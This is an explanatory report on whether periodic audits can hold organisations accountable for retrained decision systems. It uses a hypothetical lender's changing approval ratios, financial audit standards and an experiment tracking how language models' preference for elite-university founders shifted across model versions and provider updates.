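# Audit and accountability for decision systems that are retrained

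## What accountability, audit and retraining mean

Banks, employers and public agencies use software to decide, or help staff decide, who gets a loan, who gets an interview and whose benefit claim needs a second look. Many of these systems use machine learning, in which a computer fits a statistical model to records of past cases and applies it to new ones. Lenders adopted machine learning early. *Ethics-Based Auditing of Automated Decision-Making Systems* (Mökander, 2023) cites a 2019 survey in which 37% of banks had fully automated their credit scoring, a share that has probably risen since.

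A common proposal for keeping these organisations answerable is an audit, in which someone other than the builders examines the system against a stated standard. But the audited system may not stay in use for long. Organisations retrain their models on newer data, switch suppliers and adjust settings, so the software used to refuse an applicant in April can differ from the software audited in January. Whether the January audit can make anyone answerable for the April refusal depends partly on how much such systems change and partly on what accountability requires.

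A hypothetical lender uses a model to score 10,000 loan applicants a month, 5,000 from group A and 5,000 from group B. The lender retrains the model every month, which means fitting it again on newer repayment records. An auditor examines the system each January.

### Accountability

The word "accountability" often serves as general praise for an institution that is open, fair and responsive. Mark Bovens complained in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) that, used this way, it resembles "a dustbin filled with good intentions". He was writing about European Union governance and wanted a definition that would let an observer check whether an official or organisation was accountable. He defined accountability as a relation in which one party, the actor, must explain and justify what it did to another, the forum. The forum can question the actor and judge the answers, and the actor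 may face consequences.

Account-giving in this sense has three stages. First the actor informs the forum about its conduct and, particularly after a failure, explains and defends it. Next the forum questions the actor about whether the information is adequate and whether the conduct was legitimate. Then the forum passes judgement, and a negative judgement may lead to a fine, a civil remedy, a disciplinary measure or simply damaging publicity. Scholars have disagreed over whether the definition should include consequences, since some consider reporting and debate enough. Bovens includes them. The possibility of consequences, even if nobody imposes them, distinguishes giving an account from providing information as a courtesy.

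In the example, the actor is the lending company, because its model cannot owe anybody a justification. The forum might be a financial regulator, a court, or an applicant who wants to know why they were refused. Bovens had public bodies in mind, but the definition fits a private company equally well, provided that some forum is entitled to a justification from it.

In American lending that proviso is unsettled. On 22 April 2026 the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau published a rule on disparate impact, the legal theory that a neutral-looking practice can be unlawful because it falls harder on one group. The bureau now holds that the federal credit-discrimination statute does not authorise such liability, which is a new position for it, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026). In October the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association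 of community developers challenged the rule in federal court (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). California's legislators had meanwhile passed a bill to let the state step up its own enforcement (Place, 2026, *As feds retreat, California boosts fair-lending enforcement*). Interest in the same approval figures may therefore shift from a federal agency to a state agency from one year to the next.

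Accountability differs from transparency and control. Transparency means that information is available. A lender that posts its approval rates on its website is transparent, which helps any forum that chooses to look, but no particular body has to look and the lender does not have to answer questions. Control is broader than accountability. A regulator that orders the lender to cap its interest rates controls the lender without asking it to account for its conduct.

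Responsibility is harder to separate from accountability. In *New Forms of Accountability and EU-Governance* (2007), Bovens points out that Dutch has two words, *verantwoordelijkheid* for responsibility and *verantwoording* for the rendering of an account, and that both derive from the verb for answering. An analyst who picked a bad approval threshold bears some responsibility for the refusals that followed, even if nobody ever asks the analyst about it. How responsibility divides among suppliers, users and staff is disputed. Legal liability is exposure to a legal penalty or a claim for compensation. Courts are one of several kinds of forum, although Bovens considers legal accountability the least ambiguous kind because courts judge by detailed legal standards. An ombudsman can demand an account where no one is liable, and an insurer can settle a claim against the lender without the lender's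 staff giving any explanation.

### Audits and the people who carry them out

Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *AI auditing*, define an audit as an independent assessment of an identified target against articulated expectations, with accountability as its open or implied aim. Independent auditors must be operationally distinct from the team that engineered the system, but they may work for the same company. If the product team examines its own work, Diakopoulos (2026) suggests in *Auditing AI Behavior* calling it an "evaluation" instead. The expectations can be as vague as a set of principles or as exact as a numerical threshold, but without them there is no standard that the system could fail to meet. The audited property is the feature that the auditor measures against these expectations, which for the lender is the gap between the two groups' approval rates.

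Auditors differ in their ties to the organisation they examine. An internal auditor is on its staff, like a bank employee who reviews the bank's models. A contracted auditor works for an outside firm that the organisation hires. An independent auditor has no contract with the organisation, and may be a regulator, an academic or a journalist. The literature has no agreed labels for these roles. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) uses "external" for a hired outside party, while Birhane and colleagues use it for an auditor with no contract. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) labels the parties by number instead.

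| Source | Own staff, apart from the builders | Outside firm on hire | No contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birhane and colleagues | internal | internal | external |
| *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* | internal | external | third-party |
| *Addressing the regulatory gap* | first-party | second-party | third-party |

*Outsider Oversight* (2022) uses "third party" to cover ostensibly independent firms hired specifically for the audit, and by convention, investigations by journalists and academics do not count as audits. Readers therefore learn little from a company's statement that it has passed an external or third-party audit unless they know who chose and paid the auditor.

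Auditors without a contract struggle to obtain the information they need, and companies may retaliate against them, according to Birhane and colleagues. Internal auditors have access to that information, but outsiders tend not to trust their findings and seldom see them, according to Verma, Padh and Thelisson in *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025). Contracted auditors fall between these two groups, and their client pays them. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) therefore counts work by outside contractors as self-assessment unless there are robust safeguards against conflicts of interest.

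*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes such safeguards for the companies that build the most advanced models, including disclosure of financial ties, standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between industry and audit. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026), which concerns AI agents, argues for treating independence as a matter of degree rather than as present or absent. That seems right for lending too, since a contracted auditor with a fixed fee and a public report is likely to be more independent than one who hopes for next year's contract.

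Audits also differ in what they examine. In an audit of outputs, the auditor takes a month of the lender's approvals and refusals, or feeds test applications into the model, and compares the results for the two groups. An audit of processes examines who in the organisation signs off a new version, which tests the version must pass before release, and what happens to complaints. An output audit can reveal a gap between the groups without revealing how it arose, and an organisation can pass a process audit even when its results are bad. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* describes how Google submitted a privacy assessment that suggested perfect compliance for a period in which several courts had ruled against its services. Such assessments, which US regulators often require in settlements, compare a firm with its own goals rather than an outside standard, so the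 case is stronger evidence against weak standards than against process audits as such.

Even an audit of outputs can be too narrow. In aerospace, auditors test the whole system for system-level faults, according to *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026). For AI, the paper cites a count in which more than 57% of responsible AI measures target the model and only 3% target the full system. An auditor who studies only the lender's scores will miss the approval threshold that turns a score into a refusal.

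### What an audit leaves to others

An audit produces information, but Diakopoulos stresses that this does not guarantee accountability, since forums must still understand the information and use it. In Bovens's terms, an audit can supply much of the first stage and good questions for the second, but someone other than the auditor usually has to carry out the third. Bovens makes a similar point about public audit offices, many of which can expose waste and suggest improvements but cannot enforce them. Parliament has to press the minister, who can then press the agency.

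Meta's civil rights audit illustrates the gap. The company, then called Facebook, commissioned the audit in 2018 under pressure from Congress and civil rights groups. Two outsiders led it: Laura Murphy, formerly of the American Civil Liberties Union, and Megan Cacace, a lawyer at Relman Colfax. In their final report of July 2020, they called the company's approach "too reactive and piecemeal". Meta's chief operating officer, Sheryl Sandberg, replied that the company would adopt more of their proposals, but not all. The German Marshall Fund judged that the auditors had shown the necessary independence, but no mechanism existed to enforce change, and bad publicity was not enough.

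Other audits have been disappointing too. Birhane and colleagues reviewed 341 academic audit studies, along with work by journalists, law firms, regulators and others, and found that only some audits led to outcomes such as a product recall, a redesign or a new rule. Whether an audit leads to action depends partly on how its findings are stated. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* asks for a definite result, such as pass or fail, so that other people can act on it. However, a definite result can mislead if the test is too narrow. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026) cites studies of New York City's law on hiring software, under which an audit can meet every legal requirement and still be an incomplete assessment of bias.

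### Decisions with and without human review

A system is autonomous when its output takes effect without human review. If the lender's system works this way, an applicant who scores below the threshold receives a refusal that no employee has read. In a semi-autonomous system, a person confirms the output or can override it. Mökander treats autonomy as a matter of degree. For example, a loan officer with thirty seconds for each file reviews it less thoroughly than one with half an hour.

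Human review complicates an audit because the approval rates then reflect the officers' decisions as well as the model's. Officers might overturn refusals more often for group A than for group B, and the model's scores would not show this. Review also does not make a faulty model harmless. Amazon's recruitment software learned from past résumés, most of them from men, to mark down résumés containing words associated with women. Mökander notes that Amazon maintained its recruiters never relied on the recommendations alone, but the company still scrapped the tool. The lender could use its model with or without human review, and the approval rates given below count final decisions.

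### Four kinds of change

A version is one fixed state of a system's model, settings, thresholds and surrounding software. The lender's monthly retraining is the most orderly way to produce a new version, because it happens on a known date and the lender can test the result before using it on any applicant.

A system that learns in use has no such pause. It adjusts itself as each repayment or default comes in, so the model that scores the last applicant of the day may differ slightly from the one that scored the first. People have traditionally traced what a machine does to its user, owner or manufacturer. Mökander argues that this is harder when systems alter their own decision rules.

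The change may also come from outside the organisation. Many organisations buy their models from a provider, which supplies the system, and are themselves the deployer, which uses it to make decisions. A provider can replace the model behind a service while the deployer's own software stays the same, and the deployer may have little say. Davis and colleagues describe Belo, an Argentine financial technology firm that lost access to Anthropic's Claude models without warning. The cut-off disrupted service for more than 60 accounts, and the firm's only recourse was an online form. A silent replacement would be harder to notice than a complete loss of access like Belo's.

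In drift, the remaining kind, the model stays the same while the applicants change, or while the link between their characteristics and their repayments changes. Suppose the model approves 50% of group B applicants with long credit histories and 20% of those with short ones. If half of the group's applicants have short histories, its approval rate is 35%. If that share rises to 57%, the rate falls to about 33%. An auditor who asks only whether the lender has changed its software will miss the drift.

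### The lender in January and in April

In January the lender approves 40% of group A (2,000 people) and 35% of group B (1,750 people). The auditor summarises the gap as an impact ratio, the less favoured group's approval rate divided by the more favoured group's, which is 35/40, or 0.875. By April, after three more rounds of retraining, the lender approves 42% of group A (2,100 people) and 33% of group B (1,650 people), and the ratio has dropped to 33/42, or about 0.79.

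The auditor's benchmark is four-fifths, or 0.8. January passes and April narrowly fails; 30 more approvals in group B would have brought April's ratio up to 0.8. The overall approval rate does not show this change, because it is 37.5% in both months, or 3,750 loans out of 10,000 applications.

The benchmark comes from American employment law. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2010), federal enforcement agencies generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, and the rule was still in the 2024 edition. Its future is doubtful because the Justice Department has advised the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal law on job discrimination, that the commission's disparate-impact guidelines are unconstitutional. The commission has also proposed rescinding the selection guidelines that employers have used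 for 50 years. Experts quoted in *Disparate Impact Shift Puts HR in a Compliance 'Gray Area'* (Maurer, 2026) nevertheless advise employers to keep analysing adverse impact. Before any final rule had appeared, the National Law Review reported that the federal agenda projected final action on part of the selection guidelines for November 2026, with effect from January 2027.

None of this was ever a rule for federal lending supervision, so the lender's audit adopts four-fifths only as a benchmark. The benchmark is crude because the ratio doesn't account for why the rates differ. A figure below 0.8 gives a forum grounds for asking questions but does not prove discrimination. In April, no forum has the figure, because the lender's latest audit report still gives 0.875 and the next auditor doesn't come until January.

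## Why an audit result may stop being true

Suppose the lender refuses an applicant from group B in April, and the applicant complains to a regulator. The regulator consults the latest audit report and finds January's ratio of 0.875. Nothing in the report shows that this ratio no longer holds.

Minkkinen, Laine and Mäntymäki (2022) explained in *Continuous Auditing of Artificial Intelligence* that auditors have traditionally worked in cycles, so each audit covers one point in time, and a system that complies with a standard then may not comply later. They worried most about systems that adapt as they run, and noted that many others use fairly static models with periodic updates. The lender's model gets only periodic updates, yet three of them took it below the benchmark.

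The argument has four premises:

1. To hold an actor to account for a decision, a forum needs true evidence about the system that made it.
2. An audit gives evidence about the version that the auditor tested.
3. Retraining can change the audited property.
4. The people who rely on the audit often cannot see that the property has changed.

A periodic audit alone therefore cannot provide accountability for a retrained system. This conclusion depends on all four premises. For instance, if the regulator could see that the ratio had changed, it could ask for a new audit, and the old one would do little harm.

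### Whether a forum needs evidence about the system

A regulator could hold the lender accountable without knowing anything about April's model. Accountability concerns an actor's conduct, which includes refusing people with a model that nobody has tested since January. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026), a study of bias audits of language models that companies rent from a provider, cites an older view that firms are responsible even for the "inscrutable algorithms they develop". On that view, a regulator could fine the lender for neglecting its tests without calculating April's ratio.

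The fine would address the neglect but would not establish whether the applicant's refusal was justified. To judge that, or how many other people's cases should be reconsidered, somebody has to know how April's version treated group B. The premise therefore holds for decisions, though not for every failing a forum might want to punish. An outdated report can also be worse than no report, because the lender can cite it in its defence and a regulator who reads 0.875 has less reason to investigate.

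Even accurate evidence may not settle a dispute about a system. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) describes the dispute over COMPAS, software used in American criminal justice to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found racial disparities in false positives, meaning people wrongly rated as likely to reoffend. The developer replied that the scores were calibrated, meaning that a given score implied the same risk whatever the defendant's race. The two sides were measuring different properties, so more recent data would not have shown which one a court should care about.

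### Auditing the process instead of the version

An auditor can examine how the lender produces versions of its decision system, rather than just one version. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends this wider scope for leading AI companies, with auditors assessing their safety and security practices as a whole. Vadlamani and colleagues also want audits to cover both the development process and the finished product. The reasoning is that if the process is sound, every version it produces will be too, including those not yet trained.

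Suppose the lender forbids staff to put a new version into use unless its impact ratio on a set of test applications is at least 0.8. In January the auditor confirms that staff follow this rule. That finding is more useful for judging later versions than a single month's ratio, but it depends on the test applications. Suppose they came from January's applicants, when half of group B had short credit histories. April's version approves 50% of group B applicants with long histories and 20% of those with short ones, so the group's approval rate in the test is 35%. Group A's rate is 42%, which gives a ratio of 0.83, and staff release the version. By April, however, 57% of group B's applicants have short histories. Their actual approval rate is about 33%, so the actual ratio is 0.79, below the benchmark even though staff followed the rule.

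Financial auditors have long had to decide how far to trust a client's procedures. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the standards for audits of listed companies. Its *AS 2201* covers audits of internal control, the procedures a company uses to keep its financial reports reliable. An auditor who finds good controls may adjust how much checking to do on the figures themselves, but must still do some for every part of the accounts where a material error is reasonably possible. The auditor also may not infer from error-free figures that a control works.

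A process audit of the lender supports only the conditional claim that later versions will pass as long as staff keep to the process and the release test measures the right thing. The audit makes later test results and approval figures more trustworthy, but the regulator still needs April's test result to find out whether April's version passed, and April's approval figures to find out what happened to that month's applicants.

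### Properties that survive retraining

Some audit results stay true after a system is retrained. If a lender never gives its model applicants' postcodes, retraining on the same inputs cannot make the model use postcodes directly, although it may learn to use other characteristics that correlate with them. An auditor's finding about which inputs the model receives stays true until someone changes the list of inputs.

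Versions can also share a property because they learned from the same material. If the lender fits its model to the last 36 months of repayment records, the March and April versions share 35 months of records. Any past unfairness in the records will probably affect both. Facchini gives a similar explanation for why language models from different providers favoured start-up founders from elite universities. The models learned from similar data, which reflect how investors typically rewarded an elite education in the past.

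How much this helps depends on how precise a finding the forum needs. In both January and April the lender approves group A more often than group B, so a report that gave only the direction of the gap would still be true. A reported ratio of 0.875 would no longer be correct, and the four-fifths benchmark depends on the ratio. In Facchini's measurements, the direction of the preference also persisted while its size changed. A vague finding tends to stay true for longer, but it is less useful to a forum that has to enforce a threshold.

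Bias may also persist in a part of the process that the original audit did not cover. Facchini recounts a 2021 study of ride-sharing by Mejia and Parker. Earlier researchers had documented discrimination when drivers received a request. After the platforms changed what drivers could see at that stage, Mejia and Parker no longer found discrimination there, but they found it in cancellations after drivers had accepted. An auditor who repeated the original test would have reported an improvement. Similarly, the lender could approve both groups at the same rate but give group B worse interest rates.

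Retraining can change an audited property, even if it doesn't change every property. An audit's findings can still last across retraining, provided that the auditor can explain why the property should carry over from one version to the next.

### Making changes visible

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examines nine companies that sell access to their own AI models. It defines a "silent update" as a change that materially affects a system's behaviour without public disclosure. Eight of the companies publish release notes, but only two use them to flag changes relevant to safety. None publishes enough for an outsider to confirm that the model answering a request is the one described in the company's safety evaluation. The study drew on public documents and ordinary customer access, so the companies may keep better records internally, but outsiders cannot rely on those. An applicant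 to the lender has no public documents to consult.

Requiring companies to give notice before they change a model is the obvious remedy, and one lender has worked under such a requirement. In 2020 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau gave Upstart, which uses AI to underwrite and price loans, a "no-action letter", a promise not to act against a company for legal violations on specified matters. In return, Upstart had to tell the bureau about significant changes to its model before making them. On 13 April 2022 Upstart gave notice that it planned to add a large number of new variables, and the bureau wanted time to study the consequences. Upstart then asked to end the arrangement. According to Reg Report's *Bureau terminates lending firm’s ‘no action letter’ over fair lending laws* (2022), the company said it had to "respond to the rapid pace of change in credit markets" and expected more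 urgent revisions. The bureau agreed to end it, so Upstart could change its model without the bureau's review.

The episode shows that notice can work, because the bureau learned of the change in advance. It also shows that notice can be burdensome when a review follows. Upstart could leave because the arrangement was voluntary. A legal duty would have kept it there, but lawmakers would still have to decide which changes trigger the duty. Abraham and Bucknall suggest matching the duty to the change. Under their proposal, a large shift in capability would require a full re-evaluation, a measurable drift in behaviour would require updated documents, and a change to a component such as a content filter would require a logged disclosure. They offer their numerical thresholds only as illustrations, and they warn that companies might optimise for the reference tests while behaviour changes elsewhere.

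Even with perfect notice, the regulator would learn only that the lender has a new version. It would receive twelve notices a year, and April's would look much like March's. Somebody would still have to measure the approval gap, and measurements have errors. If an auditor in January sampled only 500 applications from each group and found the same rates, the 95% confidence interval for the impact ratio would run from about 0.75 to 1.03. That range includes both January's 0.875 and April's 0.79, so a sample this size would not reliably distinguish the two months.

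The result of comparing a system before and after an update can also depend on how the auditor calculates uncertainty. *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating* (2026) reports repeated simulated audits of logistic regression models, a simple and common kind of statistical model, after a series of updates. The number of firm conclusions varied with the method used to calculate uncertainty. Methods that produced more correct conclusions could also produce more wrong ones, including false findings that an update had reduced the disparity. The experiments cover one type of model in controlled settings, so the error rates may be different for a real lender. Still, they give a regulator reason to ask how an auditor calculated a reported improvement before accepting it.

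### Why financial audits face less of this problem

A company's accounts begin to change the day after its auditor signs off, yet few people conclude that financial audits cannot support accountability. If the argument about retrained models applied equally to company accounts, it would wrongly rule out financial audits too.

Whether an audit opinion stays true depends largely on what it covers. *Auditing Standards of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board* distinguishes an opinion on a company's financial statements from an opinion on its internal control. Financial statements describe a period that has ended, so an accurate opinion on the lender's 2025 accounts stays accurate whatever the lender does in April 2026. April's transactions will appear in the 2026 accounts, which the auditor will examine later, so every month is eventually audited.

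The auditor examines only the January version of the lender's model each year and never examines the other eleven versions that the lender uses. Yet the regulator in the example treats January's ratio as evidence about an April refusal, although an investor would not take last year's accounts as proof of this year's profit. New York City's law on hiring software has encouraged a similar reading by letting an employer rely on one bias audit for up to a year.

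The opinion on internal control is a closer parallel, because it concerns whether something works rather than what has already happened. The auditor gives the opinion "as of" a stated date, and *AS 2201* requires the report to warn readers that controls may become inadequate when conditions change, or that compliance may deteriorate. A similar warning would be easy to add to the lender's audit report, and might have prompted the regulator to ask for newer figures.

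*AS 2201* lets an auditor reuse an old test of an automated control, such as a program that calculates interest income, under two conditions. The auditor must verify that the program has not changed since the last test, and the company's general controls over program changes, access and computer operations must be effective. Even then, the calculation may depend on other data, such as a table of interest rates, and the auditor must eventually test the program again. The method works especially well for purchased software that the vendor does not let customers modify. A retrained credit model can't meet the main condition, that the program has not changed, because retraining changes it. The method also suits rented language models poorly, because the vendor modifies them.

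When a company hands part of its financial reporting to an outside service, its auditor may rely on a report by the service's own auditor. If significant time has passed since that auditor's tests, the company's auditor must ask management about later changes at the service, and may contact or visit the service for more evidence. This works only if somebody at the company or the service knows what changed and will answer. A customer who can reach an AI provider only through an online help form may not find such a person.

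The argument is strongest against an audit that tests only the version in use on the day. A periodic audit can also look backwards, as an audit of accounts does. Each January, the auditor could examine every version that the lender used during the previous year, provided that the lender had kept the versions and the decisions. This would not prevent April's refusals, but a forum could still hold the lender to account for them, since forums commonly judge conduct after the event. The auditor would have to report each month separately. If eleven months had January's approval rates and one had April's, the ratio for the whole year would be 0.87, which would hide April's failure.

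### Temporal validity

Facchini defines the temporal validity of an audit result as the period over which it accurately describes what the audited identifier returns. An identifier is the model name that a customer's software includes in each request to a provider. Temporal validity is a property of each result, so two findings about the same model can stay true for different lengths of time. The lender's list of inputs may remain accurate for years after its January ratio is out of date.

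An organisation that runs its own model can define the period for which an audit result holds as the time during which it accurately describes the system in use. This definition covers some changes that an identifier-based one leaves out. Facchini sent each model a fixed set of invented founder profiles, so a change in the answers could not come from a change in the applicants, but the lender's impact ratio can go out of date either because the lender retrained the model or because different people applied.

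Facchini describes two ways in which a result about a rented model can stop being true. In "version drift", the provider keeps the same model behind the name but changes how it is delivered, for example by adjusting safety filters or default settings. In "product drift", the provider withdraws the model or puts a different one behind the name. The provider causes both, unlike the drift among the lender's applicants. An auditor who can see only the answers may be unable to tell version drift from product drift, so Facchini claims only that the answers returned under an identifier had changed, not why.

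Providers compete on capability and cost, so they often retrain models, redirect requests to different models and retire old ones. They make these decisions alone, and each one can change what a request returns. When that happens, the earlier audit result describes a model that customers no longer receive, and nothing in the result shows that it is out of date.

### The theory of evidence anchoring

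Facchini's theory sets out when an audit result can serve as evidence for accountability over time. It depends on two things. One is where the audited property resides, which may be in a single model or in a whole class of models. The other is who controls changes to the model, which may be the organisation that must answer for it or a third party. The theory is most developed for properties of a whole class in models that a third party controls, where it makes four propositions:

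- Class persistence: if a whole class of models shares a property, that property outlasts the provider's switch from one model to the next.
- Object-bound expiry: evidence about one specific model expires when the provider changes or replaces it, whether or not the property persists.
- Unobservable expiry: neither the organisation nor its forum can see from the evidence or the model's answers when this happens, and no provider has an obligation to announce it.
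- Misanchored accountability: the organisation therefore has to answer for a model that somebody else controls, and its evidence may describe one that the provider has already replaced.

Together, the first two claims describe a bias that is real and lasting, although the proof of it keeps going out of date. The last claim follows from the other three. Facchini names findings that would count against those three: a bias that vanished in successor models, successors that had the same effects as the originals, or a requirement that providers announce changes in advance.

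Class persistence is true almost by definition, since a property that disappeared with the next model would not have belonged to the class. An auditor can test whether a particular bias belongs to the class, but only in models that already exist. Facchini acknowledges that the theory took its current form after the first two rounds of data collection, so most of the results are consistent with the theory but do not confirm a prediction. The experiments cover only one of the four combinations of property and control. The other three are based on reasoning, which four cases help to test.

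| | The accountable organisation controls changes | A third party controls changes |
|---|---|---|
| **The property resides in one model** | In-house credit model; open-weight model on the deployer's own machines | Hiring tool built on a rented language model |
| **The property resides in the whole class** | Bias shared by all current models, if the deployer runs its own | Bias shared by all current models, if the deployer rents one |

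The lender's in-house credit model falls in the top left of the grid, where Facchini is most optimistic. Facchini considers it mostly safe to assume that a system stays the same when an organisation builds and runs it, because the organisation decides when to change it. But the lender changes its model every month. Because it controls the model, it knows when the January figures have become obsolete and can order a new test, so a regulator can reasonably demand one. That control does not keep the figures valid for longer or ensure that the regulator knows they have expired. The grid shows who can answer for a change but not how often changes happen.

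An open-weight model, whose developer publishes the trained parameters for anyone to download, falls in the same cell but can be far more stable. A company that runs a downloaded copy keeps the same model until it chooses to replace it. If the instructions and settings also stay the same, a test on a fixed set of applications should give much the same result in April as in January. Facchini concludes that the "classic audit" applies here. That seems right for tests on fixed applications, although approval rates among real applicants may still change.

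The hiring tool belongs in the top right if the audited flaw is specific to the rented model it uses. If an auditor finds that this model, unlike its competitors, marks down applicants who have taken career breaks, a later change by the provider could remove the flaw or make it worse, and the employer might not notice either change. One of Facchini's two remedies is to hold the provider accountable for such changes by requiring it to give notice, keep fixed versions stable and identify the model behind every answer. With that information, the employer would at least know which model its audit described.

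The other remedy is to audit a whole class of models, which suits a bias that all current models share. If several models favour graduates of famous universities, that finding can remain true after any one of them is replaced. It would be better evidence of the bias's direction than of its size. The employer could not escape the bias by switching to another current model or by running a model on its own machines. It could remove the university's name from each application before the model reads it, but an auditor would then have to test whether the model still favoured those graduates because of other details, such as prizes or previous employers.

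## How much behaviour changes between versions

An audit done in January misleads a regulator in April only if the audited property has changed since. Facchini measured one such property in rented language models at three dates over 13 months. Facchini's theory of evidence anchoring predicts that a shared bias lasts longer than the evidence about any one model. Other researchers have measured how updates affect hospital risk models, credit models and the people who work with them.

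### Facchini's experiment

Facchini told each language model that it was an experienced venture capitalist, showed it a short pitch for an AI language-learning tool with the founder's name and university, and asked whether it would invest and how many euros. Only the name and university varied. The 36 names signalled the founder's gender and one of six origins. The universities were three elite ones (Harvard, Oxford and Tsinghua) and three others (Utah, Sussex and the Harbin Institute of Technology). Every name appeared with every university, which gives 216 profiles. Each model judged each profile 25 times, so one run took 5,400 requests.

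The first round, on 14 September 2025, covered four models, and the second, exactly a year later, covered six. In the third round, five weeks later in October 2026, Facchini tested six models on the original pitch and five new pitches. The three rounds took 248,400 requests in total.

The audit measured how much more money the models gave to founders from elite universities. Facchini chose this premium because it was large and common to all the models, so a real change would stand out from random variation. Facchini does not call the premium unfair, since an elite degree is not a protected characteristic and favouring it might have some economic justification. The study expresses the premium in standard deviations, which means dividing the difference between the average amounts for founders with and without elite degrees by the typical spread of the amounts. For example, a gap of €17,000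 is 0.47 standard deviations if the spread is about €36,000.

### The same model name a year later

By September 2026, only one of the four original models, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, was still available under its old name. Facchini requested it as a dated snapshot, a version with its release date in the name that is meant to stay fixed. Its elite premium had fallen from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations, or from about €17,000 to €13,000. The prompts were identical in both years, so their wording cannot explain the fall.

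The fall is statistically significant if each of the 5,400 replies counts as a separate piece of evidence (p = 0.029). But the model's replies are more generous for some names than for others, and the study used only 36 names. A stricter test of whether the result would hold for other names gives p = 0.084. Facchini also tested nine effects, including those of gender and origin, which raises the chance of a false positive. After a correction for this, the stricter p-value rises to 0.585, and none of the other eight effects is significant either.

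However, the nine effects did change when tested together (p = 0.005). For example, founders with French names received 0.30 standard deviations more than those with white American names in 2025, but had no advantage a year later. The evidence is therefore stronger for a change in the overall pattern than for a change in any particular effect. When Facchini repeated the test five weeks later, the elite premium was 0.38, so it had moved by about 0.01 in five weeks, compared with 0.10 in a year. This makes ordinary variation between runs a less likely explanation, although one repeat is not enough to measure that variation properly.

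The change was also modest. Facchini's tests rule out a shift in the elite premium as large as 0.20, so a regulator who needed only a rough estimate of how strongly GPT-4.1 favoured elite founders could still have used the 2025 result. The identity of the 2025 model is somewhat uncertain, because Facchini's software did not then record which model had answered and no billing record for GPT-4.1 survives from that month. The identification is based on the saved program that sent the requests.

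### Successor models

Providers had retired or withdrawn the other three models, so Facchini tested the successors they offered. The direction of the bias did not change, as the elite premium was positive in all 16 runs on the original pitch. Across the six pitches and six models tested in October, the premium was statistically significant in 33 of 36 combinations, and all three exceptions involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

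The size of the bias was much less stable, and whether it grew or shrank depends on the unit.

| Provider | Original model: gap in euros (standard deviations) | Successor: gap in euros (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 12,966 (0.37) | 24,987 (0.34) |
| Google | 32,141 (0.42) | 21,051 (0.41) |
| DeepSeek | 31,421 (0.24) | 75,055 (0.77) |
| Mistral | 24,084 (0.23) | 19,691 (0.51) |

Mistral's newer model gave elite founders a smaller premium in euros than its predecessor did, but the premium in standard deviations more than doubled because the newer model's amounts varied far less between requests. OpenAI's newer model nearly doubled the premium in euros, while the premium in standard deviations fell slightly. In both cases, an auditor could report an improvement or a deterioration depending on the unit, so a comparison between versions means little unless the auditor chooses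 the unit beforehand.

DeepSeek's original model funded elite founders 7 percentage points more often than other founders and, among those it funded, gave the elite ones €30,435 more. In its successor, the difference in amounts shrank to €9,403, but the difference in funding rates grew to 33 percentage points. An auditor who checked only the amounts would have seen the bias fall by two-thirds and missed the wider gap in funding rates.

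The original DeepSeek model funded 58.9% of all requests, half of which concerned elite founders. It must therefore have funded about 62.3% of elite founders and 55.5% of other founders, and dividing the second rate by the first gives an impact ratio of 0.89. The successor's overall rate of 73.9% implies rates of about 90.7% and 57.2%, a ratio of 0.63. The original would have passed the four-fifths benchmark and the successor would have failed it badly, even though the successor funded a slightly larger share of other founders.

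Taken together, the nine effects differed between original and successor in all four pairs. For the elite premium alone, only DeepSeek's difference remains significant after the strictest correction. Facchini measured OpenAI's two models on the same day but measured the other three originals a year before their successors, so those three comparisons combine the effect of a new model with anything else that changed during the year. The wording of the pitch also affects the figures. Excluding GPT-5.6 Sol, whose premium was slightly negative for one pitch, each model's largest premium was between 1.6 and 2.7 times its smallest. However, the pitches always ran in the same order, so some of that variation may reflect changes during the test.

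### Changes within five weeks

Five models kept the same name between September and October 2026. GPT-4.1 and the DeepSeek and Mistral successors showed no statistically significant change after correction, but Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 did. Its premium rose from 0.71 to 0.88 standard deviations, and the gap in euros nearly doubled, from about €37,000 to €71,000. Facchini's software, settings and prompts had not changed, and Anthropic returned the same model name with each answer in both months.

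The premium in GPT-5.6 Sol halved, from 0.34 to 0.17, but this drop did not pass the test by founder name. The premium also varied within the September run, from 0.27 in the first half to 0.42 in the second. Facchini therefore attributes the October figure to instability rather than an update, and says that even Claude's change could be noise, because one repeat per model does not show how much each varies when nothing has changed. Two competent auditors who tested GPT-5.6 Sol five weeks apart could report very different figures even if neither they nor the provider had changed anything. Repeating the first test on several days would at least show an auditor how large a later difference must be to suggest a new version.

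The study covers one task and one set of names, and Facchini did not check whether readers associate those names with the intended genders and origins. The findings on origin are the weakest because each origin group has only three names per gender.

### What providers tell their customers

A customer could avoid much of this testing if the provider announced every change. Facchini reviewed 43 passages from the public documents and contracts of the five providers and of Together AI, which hosted the DeepSeek models. The promised notice before a provider withdraws a generally available model ranged from none to six months.

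| Company | Stated notice | What happened to a tested model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months | 3 months' notice for GPT-4.1 |
| Google | None for stable models | About 3.5 months' notice for Gemini 2.0 Flash |
| Mistral | 6 months | 3 months' notice for its 2024 model |
| Together AI | 2 to 3 weeks | Withdrew DeepSeek-V3.1; only the removal date is documented |
| Anthropic | 60 days | Claude Fable 5.1 still available |

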